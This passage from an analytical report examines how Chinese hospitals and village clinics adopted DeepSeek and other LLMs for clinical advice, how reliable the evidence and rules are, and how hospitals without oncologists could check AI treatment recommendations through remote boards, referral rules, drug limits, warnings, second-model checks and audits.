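| Test cases and methods | 0 |

Four of the deployments were for oncology, and 41 named no specialty. Only one hospital said it required the physician to take final responsibility.

From these disclosures alone, the share of deployments that hospitals tested could be anywhere from 36% to 100%, because a WeChat post is publicity and a hospital might test a model thoroughly without mentioning it there. The dates suggest that the share tested thoroughly wasn't close to 100%. The first hospital announced its deployment on 10 February, less than four weeks after DeepSeek's first release, and 36 more deployments followed within a month. In that time a hospital can test a model on a few dozen old cases, but it can't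 find out what happens to patients. Jiang and colleagues believe that most of the hospitals had not done a comprehensive assessment.

The hospitals that gave results reported 85% to 95% accuracy for treatment recommendations, compared with about 64% to 87% in published studies. The hospitals might have had easier cases or better-adapted models, but selective reporting could also produce such a gap. If many hospitals each tested 20 cases with a model that is correct 80% of the time, about one in five would see at least 18 correct answers by luck. If only those hospitals published, their results would average 92%.

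The published studies are not a strong standard either. Of the 27 that Jiang and colleagues found, 22 used simulated cases, the median number of cases was 21, and none tested a version that any of the hospitals had deployed. Thirteen warned of inappropriate recommendations, a risk that only one of the 58 hospital disclosures mentioned. A later review by Zhang and colleagues, covering publications up to November 2025, found that DeepSeek often did about as well as commercial models, but that its performance varied between specialties and it sometimes made things up.

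Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed hospitals across China that installed DeepSeek-R1 early (*Large-scale Local Deployment of DeepSeek-R1 in Pilot Hospitals in China*). Liu, Xie and colleagues asked medical professionals across the country about their use of DeepSeek, mainly for clinical notes (*Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*). Both surveys are cross-sectional, so they can show where the model was in use and what staff thought of it at one point in time, but not how many patients received wrong advice or whether anyone noticed.

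A group that included Wong Tien Yin, an eye specialist who heads Tsinghua University's medical schools, published a commentary in the medical journal JAMA in 2025 that warned of DeepSeek's risks but did not measure harm. According to The Star, they feared that DeepSeek's plausible but false answers could cause "substantial clinical risk" if doctors relied on them uncritically, while cautious doctors would have to spend scarce time checking them. They also warned that installing DeepSeek locally makes each hospital responsible for its own data security, which many are poorly equipped to handle.

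The top 100 hospitals have specialists who can reject a bad recommendation. Wong's group was also worried about people in under-served areas, who now have AI advice on complex illnesses but often lack the clinical oversight to use it safely.

### Village clinicians and the case for the software

The Wire China reports on an 11-year-old girl from a village in Jiangxi province who had a fever and a cough that wouldn't go away. A local clinic kept her on an intravenous drip for days. A larger health centre then found fluid in her lungs and other organs, and a city hospital sent her to the provincial capital, where surgeons operated. She had an aggressive lymphoma, and her mother took her to Shanghai for chemotherapy.

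Her first clinicians needed to recognise sooner that this was not flu and send her elsewhere; they didn't need to choose a chemotherapy regimen. An LLM that prompted an earlier referral could have helped. A mistaken prompt would usually have meant an unnecessary journey for the family, whereas a mistaken regimen could kill. The case for the software is therefore much stronger when it advises village clinicians on whom to refer than when it advises a county hospital on which cancer drugs to give.

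Village care without AI could be much better. The Wire China cites a 2020 Lancet article that found as few as a fifth of village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. Fewer than half of those who did could prescribe the right treatment, so on these figures fewer than one patient in ten would be both diagnosed and treated correctly. Patients know that local care is poor, and many travel to city hospitals instead. Only about a tenth of China's hospitals are in the top tier, but they handle half of all admissions.

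In another study that the magazine describes, Ernie Bot, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, correctly diagnosed asthma and unstable angina 77% of the time. Physicians in Luohe, a small city in Henan province, were correct 25% of the time. If these physicians always followed Ernie Bot's diagnosis, their wrong diagnoses would fall from 75 to 23 per 100 patients.

Ernie Bot's advice on tests and drugs was much worse. It requested unnecessary laboratory tests and prescribed inappropriate drugs at high rates, as Chinese physicians also tend to do. The researchers suspected bias in its training data. A model with this fault could give a village clinician the right diagnosis and still reinforce a habit of prescribing inappropriate drugs. Clinics may have little reason to resist such advice, because Chinese health providers often earn more when doctors order more tests and drugs. Winnie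 Yip, a health policy professor at Harvard, told the magazine that AI was promising where qualified clinicians are lacking, but that it was unclear whether anyone had verified the claims made about the products.

### Results from primary care

Chinese primary care clinics used diagnostic software before DeepSeek existed. iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, has supplied a diagnostic assistant to township and village clinics since the late 2010s, starting in Anhui province. In 2017, one of its systems passed the written part of the national licensing examination for doctors. The examination tests medical knowledge, so passing it doesn't show whether patients recover faster when a village doctor uses the system.

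Doctors soon took up DeepSeek too. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* (2025) cites a survey in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, in which 64.3% of general practitioners said they were actively using it. A community health centre in Hohhot, in northern China, built a DeepSeek-based system covering 7,000 diseases. The centre reported that the system recognised urgent conditions with 98.6% accuracy and stopped 136 inappropriate prescriptions during its trial phase. The prescription figure comes without a comparison group or a count of prescriptions checked, so it doesn't show how many inappropriate prescriptions the system missed or how many appropriate ones it blocked.

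Some of the reported gains are hard to believe. Youxian People's Hospital in Mianyang, Sichuan, said that DeepSeek saved its general practitioners 15 to 20 minutes per patient and let them see about 30% more patients a day. If *t* is the original time per patient and *s* the time saved, seeing 30% more patients in the same working day means that:

*t* / (*t* − *s*) = 1.3, so *t* ≈ 4.3 × *s*

A saving of 15 to 20 minutes would then imply that each patient used to take 65 to 87 minutes, far longer than an ordinary GP visit. The hospital may have counted follow-up paperwork, or the doctors may have used some of the time for other work.

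Wong led a more rigorous study, which tested a model for diabetic eye disease. Primary-care physicians who used it identified the disease faster and more accurately, and patients who followed its advice managed their diabetes better, although they may have differed in other ways from patients who didn't. The researchers had trained the model for this one condition, using 21 datasets from seven countries, so the study provides little evidence about how well an LLM would work if a clinic downloaded it to use for every illness.

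*Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* notes that few randomised trials had tested whether DeepSeek works in clinical care. The Kenyan trial of a different LLM is still better evidence about clinicians without senior support than any of the Chinese centres' reports on DeepSeek.

### A target for AI and a ban on AI prescriptions

In October 2025 China's National Health Commission and four other authorities set national targets for AI in health care. By 2030, nearly all primary-care institutions, including community and village clinics, should have AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). Hospitals in the upper two of China's three tiers should generally use AI to help read scans and make clinical decisions. Some regions want to move faster. The Xinjiang Health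 Commission's plan for its far-western region, *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, aims for routine use of diagnostic AI in primary care by 2028. The national health plan to 2030 also promotes technology-assisted diagnosis but sets no figure for AI coverage.

Since 2022, China's national rules on online care have required the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription, and have banned AI from generating prescriptions automatically. Hunan province repeated the ban in February 2025, as hospitals rushed to install DeepSeek. Hunan Provincial Government's *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (2025) says that every electronic prescription must come from a physician certified under the province's medical insurance system. Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026) describes guidelines for online pharmacies that the national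 drug regulator issued in May 2026. According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, the guidelines forbid pharmacies from replacing prescription review with AI.

The target and the bans are legally compatible because AI may give advice almost everywhere, but a human must prescribe. The 2022 ban also applies only to online care, although Wang and Zhou advise hospitals to follow it when they set up DeepSeek. As under India's telemedicine guidelines, a doctor who signs a regimen copied from DeepSeek has probably complied with the rules, even if the doctor has no way to judge the regimen.

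A draft national guide on AI security in health care has the same weakness. Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) summarises the June 2026 draft, which would require physicians to review and confirm AI treatment plans and not rely on them blindly. Patients could refuse AI-assisted care, but refusing may not help them much if their only alternative is an unaided village doctor.

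The October 2025 policy directs AI for primary-care doctors at common illnesses, and reserves decision support for cancer and rare diseases for national and regional medical centres, which have specialists. This division is sensible, but a downloaded LLM in a township clinic will also answer questions about chemotherapy unless somebody restricts it. The policy also promotes AI in primary care for both assisting treatment and checking prescriptions. If a clinic used the same model for both, the check would probably miss many of the model's own mistakes.

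The policy calls for controls matched to a product's risk and users, and for testing and monitoring of large models. Detailed standards are still being developed. *AI+临床用药管理规范* (2026), a voluntary standard on AI-assisted use of medicines, states that it fills a gap in national rules. It applies in full to hospitals in the upper two tiers. Primary-care institutions in a hospital network, which are the least able to check drug advice, need only use it as a reference.

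China's device rules may not require a test either. Under the principles that Wang and Zhou describe, AI software is a medical device if it processes data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Software that is new to medicine and helps plan treatment falls into class III, the strictest class. But software that uses only patients' complaints and the written conclusions of test reports may not count as a device, much as in the United States.

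### Who pays when a local model is wrong

Chinese law gives an injured patient two main routes to compensation. In a product liability claim, the patient must show that a defective product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. In a claim over diagnosis and treatment, the patient must show that the hospital or its staff were at fault. Wang and Zhou argue that installing DeepSeek locally makes the second kind of claim more likely, which moves the cost from the maker to the hospital and the doctor.

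DeepSeek tells users its answers are for reference only. The hospital decides whether to install the model, may adapt it with its own records, and chooses what doctors may use it for. Chinese rules treat AI as an aid and leave the final decision to a qualified doctor, so a wrong treatment is legally the doctor's decision even when the model suggested it. The hospital would normally compensate the patient and could then recover the money from a doctor who was grossly negligent, for instance by following advice that plainly contradicted medical knowledge.

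The maker may still be liable. If a company builds DeepSeek into a medical product and doctors rely mainly on its recommendations, Wang and Zhou think regulators should treat the product as a medical device, and a patient could then claim for a defect. Chinese courts have not settled these questions. Wang and Zhou found no dispute over medical AI software in the public case database, and the widely shared story of a first lawsuit in Beijing in March 2025 was false.

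This division of liability is fairly reasonable for a leading hospital, whose specialists can test the model and overrule it. But a hospital without specialists would be liable for a check that its staff can't make.

Patients might also find it harder to get compensation in poorer places. When Chinese courts decide whether a doctor was at fault, they may consider the local level of medicine and the qualifications of the doctor and the institution. If a court excused a village doctor for following the software and found no defective product, the patient would receive nothing from the clinic or DeepSeek.

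## Substitutes for a specialist on site

A hospital without an oncologist can still get part of an oncologist's review from elsewhere. It mainly lacks someone to check the diagnosis and stage and judge whether the regimen fits the evidence. The table shows the most each substitute can provide.

| Substitute | Checks it can provide | Specialist time |
|---|---|---|
| Remote tumour board | Diagnosis, stage and evidence, as far as the records allow | High, because several specialists discuss each case |
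| Visiting specialists | All of them, during the visit | High, plus travel |
| Selective referral | The same as a remote board, but only for referred patients | Moderate |
| Limits on cancers and drugs | Part of the evidence check, and listed drug hazards | Low once specialists have written the rules |
| Warnings about doubtful advice | None directly, but the physician may notice more errors | None per patient |
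| A second AI | Part of the evidence check, if its errors differ from the first AI's | None per patient |
| Audit afterwards | Diagnosis, stage and evidence, but too late for most of the patients reviewed | Low to moderate |

### Remote tumour boards and telemedicine

One of the best-documented cancer services without resident oncologists opened in July 2012 at a rural district hospital in Butaro, Rwanda. The country's health ministry set it up with the charity Partners in Health and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. General doctors, internists and paediatricians provided most of the care, using written protocols and advice from oncologists elsewhere by teleconference and email. Pathologists in Boston initially examined the breast biopsies. *Implementation and Validation of Telepathology Triage at Cancer Referral Center* (Mpunga, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues, 2016) describes a later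 system for sorting cases there by telepathology (examining images of tissue from a distance).

O'Neil, Keating and colleagues (2017), in *Quality of Breast Cancer Treatment at a Rural Cancer Center in Rwanda*, reviewed the records of 150 women diagnosed with invasive breast cancer at the centre by the end of 2013 and considered 92 of them potentially curable.

| Potentially curable patients | Share |
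|---|---|
| Received at least four cycles of chemotherapy, if eligible | 74% |
| Had breast surgery | 63% |
| Completed all indicated treatment within a year, if the cancer had not progressed | 57% |
| Alive at the end of follow-up (median two years) | 62% |
| Known to have died | 24% |
| Lost to follow-up | 14% |

O'Neil and colleagues considered these survival results good compared with those of other African centres. But the study had no comparison group, and Butaro had foreign volunteers, subsidised treatment and free cancer drugs, which most district hospitals lack. Remote advice also couldn't make up for missing tests. The centre staged patients by physical examination, chest X-ray and ultrasound and seldom used CT, so it may have missed cancer that had already spread in some of the 92 women.

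Other evidence from low- and middle-income countries is thinner. At a Colombian hospital that followed cancer patients by telemedicine, rural and urban patients did not differ in emergency referrals, hospital admissions or deaths, according to *Clinical outcomes in patients with solid tumors*. This suggests that distance did not put rural patients at a large disadvantage. But both groups had telemedicine, so the study can't show how telemedicine compares with seeing an oncologist in person. A study in Botswana, cited by Niyibizi and colleagues, found that women with cervical cancer started radiotherapy sooner after biopsy if a tumour board had discussed their cases.

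The hospital also has to carry out the advice. *Analysis of management decisions and outcomes* (George, Fahdil and colleagues, 2019) followed up 95 patients discussed by a children's tumour board in Uganda. The board's decisions included 53 major changes in management and 15 changes in diagnosis. Clinicians carried out 57% of decisions overall, including 51 of 58 about chemotherapy but only 12 of 21 about surgery. A remote board may likewise recommend the right operation to a hospital with no surgeon to perform it.

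Boards can use a lot of specialist time. The four Rwandan hospitals that Niyibizi and colleagues studied held 128 meetings to discuss 239 cases, slightly fewer than two per meeting, with an average of about 11 specialists attending. If a meeting lasted an hour, each case took almost six hours of specialists' time, although the meetings also trained junior doctors. *The impact of a communal multidisciplinary tumour board on medical education* describes a shared board for bone and soft tissue tumours that discussed about ten cases per monthly meeting. A smaller panel would also save time. Doctors in the international ASCO survey, *Global Practice and Efficiency of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards*, favoured "mini" boards where a full team wasn't available.

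### Mongolia's regional cancer centre

Mongolia has invested in placing specialists closer to patients. Its Northern Regional Cancer Center, a branch of the national cancer center, opened in Erdenet on 7 September 2025. Nyamdari (2025), in *Northern Region Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment Center Opened*, reported a staff of 177, including ten doctors the national center sent from the capital. The branch has 35 beds and can give chemotherapy to 30 patients a day. UICC's *Supporting national efforts to strengthen cancer care in Mongolia* (2025) estimates that the branch serves 10% of the country's population.

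According to the prime minister, patients from the region often waited a month for a diagnosis in Ulaanbaatar and had to travel there more than ten times a year. The government expected the branch to reduce the national center's workload by up to 16%, which would partly make up for the loss of the ten doctors.

A local cancer centre can in principle provide every part of specialist review, but only for the specialties it has. Nearly a year after the opening, a breast surgeon came from Ulaanbaatar only once every two months, according to Asan Medical Center. If the woman with the breast lump had to wait for that visit, she could use up the 60 days in which the World Health Organization wants patients diagnosed.

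The Asan team that visited in August 2026 included seven physicians. In four days, the team saw about 750 patients and did 150 breast ultrasounds. They also joined local staff in examining patients before breast surgery and advised on how to operate. A visit like this can clear a backlog and teach skills, but it can't help with a decision that comes up a month later. Telemedicine can fill some of the gaps between visits. Asia Business Daily reported that a delegation took particular interest in a telemedicine system during talks on improving access to cancer treatment in Mongolia.

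No figures on outcomes at the Erdenet branch appear to be public yet. Mongolia is planning further investment in the provinces. In October 2026 the Mongolian broadcaster MNB reported that the health minister had discussed a $225 million project with the Asian Development Bank. The project would pay for buildings and equipment and strengthen emergency care and digital referrals.

### Referring only some patients

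A hospital can save specialists' time by sending them only the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong or a mistake would do most harm. Its rules might refer any patient with:

- a rare cancer
- a missing test result that could change the treatment
- a recommendation for a highly toxic drug
- a recommendation in which the software reports low confidence

Staff can apply most of these rules without knowing much oncology, since anyone can see that the HER2 result is missing.

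A Dutch evaluation, *Does multidisciplinary videoconferencing between a head-and-neck cancer centre and its partner hospital add value*, gives some support to this approach. The weekly video meetings it studied produced only eight recommendations to change a plan, but five were major changes in complex cases and made a large difference to the patients. About 70% of patients were routine cases, and the researchers suggested that leaving them out could free time for the others. But the partner hospital had its own specialists, who could presumably tell which cases were routine.

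Suppose a hospital without oncologists treats 200 cancer patients a year on the software's advice. Its rules require a remote oncologist to review 30 of these cases (15%). At 20 minutes per case, this takes ten hours a year, compared with about 67 hours to review all 200. Suppose also that the software makes ten dangerous recommendations a year, that the oncologist catches any among the reviewed cases, and that the local physician follows the software's advice in all the others.

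| Dangerous recommendations among the 30 referred | Among the other 170 | Patients who get dangerous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |

The first set of rules prevents most of the harm and uses less than a sixth of the specialist time. The second set prevents almost none of the harm and does worse than chance, since referring 30 patients at random would catch 1.5 dangerous recommendations on average.

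The second result could easily occur if the main problem is incorrect staging. A woman with a common cancer, a complete record, a standard regimen and a confident recommendation would meet none of the criteria, even if her cancer had spread to her liver and nobody had scanned it. The hospital might also not realise that its rules had failed, because an oncologist who found one dangerous recommendation in 30 supposedly difficult cases could reasonably conclude that the software was doing well.

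### Limits on cancers and drugs

A hospital can also refuse to treat cancers that its staff can't manage safely. The two Rwandan hospitals without an oncologist on site did not offer chemotherapy. A less drastic option is to restrict which drugs it gives. Many rural American hospitals give chemotherapy without an oncologist present, and *Abstracts From JADPRO Live at APSHO 2017* reports that oncologists allow only a limited list of drugs at such sites. Patients who need other drugs often have to travel to a larger hospital.

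Butaro used only a few regimens. Women with potentially curable breast cancer normally received doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide followed by paclitaxel, and the centre used single drugs to relieve symptoms in advanced disease. Staff who see the same few regimens every week are more likely to notice an unusual order. O'Neil and colleagues found that patients who received chemotherapy to cure their cancer got an average of more than 90% of the planned dose intensity (the amount of drug per unit of time) in the cycles they had. Severe drops in white blood cells were about as common as in other published studies. Non-specialists with training and remote support can therefore deliver a small set of regimens fairly well, although these figures don't show whether each patient received the right regimen.

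The permitted treatments should match what the hospital can provide. India's National Cancer Grid does this for cervical cancer. According to *Can We Apply National Cancer Grid of India Consensus Guidelines*, its guideline names MRI as the optimal scan and contrast CT as the minimal one. Software that followed such a guideline would be less likely to recommend something the patient can't get. But an adapted guideline can still mean worse treatment. Butaro had no HER2-targeted drugs and didn't routinely test for HER2, although about a quarter of the 38 women with a known result were HER2-positive.

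A hard stop blocks an order when the record contains a listed danger. It could have prevented a doctor from giving bevacizumab to the bleeding man in the Watson slides. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial, by contrast, could acknowledge a red alert and continue. Some patients need an exception, so a remote oncologist should be able to lift the stop. A hard stop won't work if nobody recorded the bleeding, and it wouldn't have blocked Watson's doubtful taxane recommendation, which depended on how to interpret a study.

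A pharmacist can compare every order with the permitted list and with the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs. Once the list exists, this takes none of an oncologist's time. Butaro gave its pharmacy staff extra training for cancer care. This check is especially useful with an LLM, which will usually answer questions about cancers the hospital isn't supposed to treat. If the pharmacy refuses to prepare any drug outside the list, staff can't carry out an LLM's advice to use one. But the pharmacist relies on the recorded diagnosis and stage, so a permitted regimen for the wrong stage will probably pass.

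### Warning the physician about doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings could help physicians catch bad advice. Their preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a randomised trial from Pakistan, where an earlier trial had found that training in AI did not make up for bad advice. The 72 physicians in the new trial had also been trained in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

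The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two nudges. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a score for each recommendation, shown with a red, yellow or green traffic light and calculated by averaging ratings from three LLMs of different families.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the nudged group 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers exceeded their registered target of 50 participants (as listed by Decentrialz), but the interval still ranges from a very small benefit to a large one. The trial can't separate the effects of the two nudges. Its main result is an overall score, which doesn't show how many planted errors the physicians caught.

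The benefit depends on the traffic light being reliable. Suppose a physician receives ten wrong recommendations and would catch three of them unaided, but with a traffic light rejects whatever is red and accepts everything else. If the light is red for seven of the ten, the physician catches seven, but if it is red for only one, the physician catches one, which is two fewer than without the light. A light that is often red for good advice would cause patients to miss treatment they needed.

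The trial probably made it fairly easy for the light to be reliable, because the researchers put the errors in deliberately and there was no particular reason for the three LLMs to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, other LLMs might make it too.

Another way to improve review is to have physicians write down their own answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an LLM's help. But when their own answer was right and the LLM's was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). Writing down an answer therefore offers only partial protection, and may offer little to a general physician who has no idea which regimen to choose.

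### A second AI as checker

A hospital could ask a second LLM to check the first one's advice, which costs almost nothing and takes no specialist's time. The check is less useful if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two LLMs both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. A hospital that chooses the two best models available may therefore get a less independent check than it would expect from their scores.

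Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect of shared errors on ten LLMs that judged other systems' answers. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

For ten judges this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Adding models therefore gives less reassurance than one would expect from their number.

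The same correlation matters when one model checks another. Suppose each is wrong about 10% of patients. If their errors were independent, the second would be wrong about 10 of every 100 patients whom the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.21, it would be wrong about 29 of them. It would be right about the other 71, so the check could be useful. Even when both were wrong, they could make different mistakes, and the disagreement could alert the physician. But these correlations come from studies of LLM judges, and nobody appears to have measured them for cancer treatment in hospitals without specialists.

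A different kind of AI may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with specialised models built to grade work against set criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model. In a hospital, both checkers would also read the same record. If that record gives the wrong stage, they could agree on the wrong regimen even if both reason correctly. A hard stop based on a drug's label is less likely to share an LLM's errors, but it covers only the dangers on its list.

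The two models will sometimes disagree, and a general physician may not know which is right. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from LLMs, warns that a plausible second opinion can push a physician towards the wrong decision. The safest rule is probably to send cases where the models disagree to a human specialist. The hospital would then be using the second AI to select patients for referral.

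### Audits, incident reports and contracts

An outside specialist can review a random sample of patients after treatment has begun. The review comes too late to help many of them, but it can reveal faults that would otherwise affect later patients. It can also test the referral rules if the sample includes patients the rules did not refer.

Suppose the invented hospital asks an oncologist to review 34 of the 170 patients it treated without referral. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 11 hours a year. The sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one dangerous recommendation if nine of the 170 patients received one, but only about a 36% chance if two did. Finding none would be fairly good evidence that the rules hadn't missed nine dangerous recommendations, but weak evidence that they hadn't missed two. This assumes that the oncologist recognises every error, which may require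 the original scans and slides as well as the notes.

In the Butaro study, O'Neil and colleagues worked with staff of the Rwandan health ministry to review records, so the review was only partly external. The main weakness they found was in surgery, since 31 potentially curable women had no recorded operation within a year of diagnosis. The reasons were often unclear from the records, and some women may have had operations elsewhere. The records also contained little about the side effects of hormone-blocking drugs, and a review of records can't detect harm that was never recorded.

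Incident reporting takes little specialist time, but it shouldn't depend on staff recognising wrong advice. A hospital could instead report events that any clinician can recognise, such as an unplanned admission during chemotherapy or a death within 30 days of a dose. An outside oncologist would then decide whether the advice contributed to the event. These reports would pick up toxic treatment better than undertreatment.

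A hospital buying software can ask for some of these safeguards in the contract. It could require the seller to pay for local validation before doctors use the system, with independent oncologists judging the advice. Reviewing 100 past cases at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours. The contract could also require a new test after each major update, prompt warning of faults found at other hospitals, and a copy of all recommendations if the seller withdraws the product. It could let the hospital cancel without penalty if the system performs poorly in testing. These terms would add to any legal duties the seller already has.

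No study appears to have tested whether contract terms like these reduce harm. A small hospital may also lack the bargaining power to get them, although a health ministry or a group of hospitals could negotiate for many at once. A hospital that downloads a free LLM has no seller to pay for the test, so it would have to arrange the 33 hours of oncologists' time itself.
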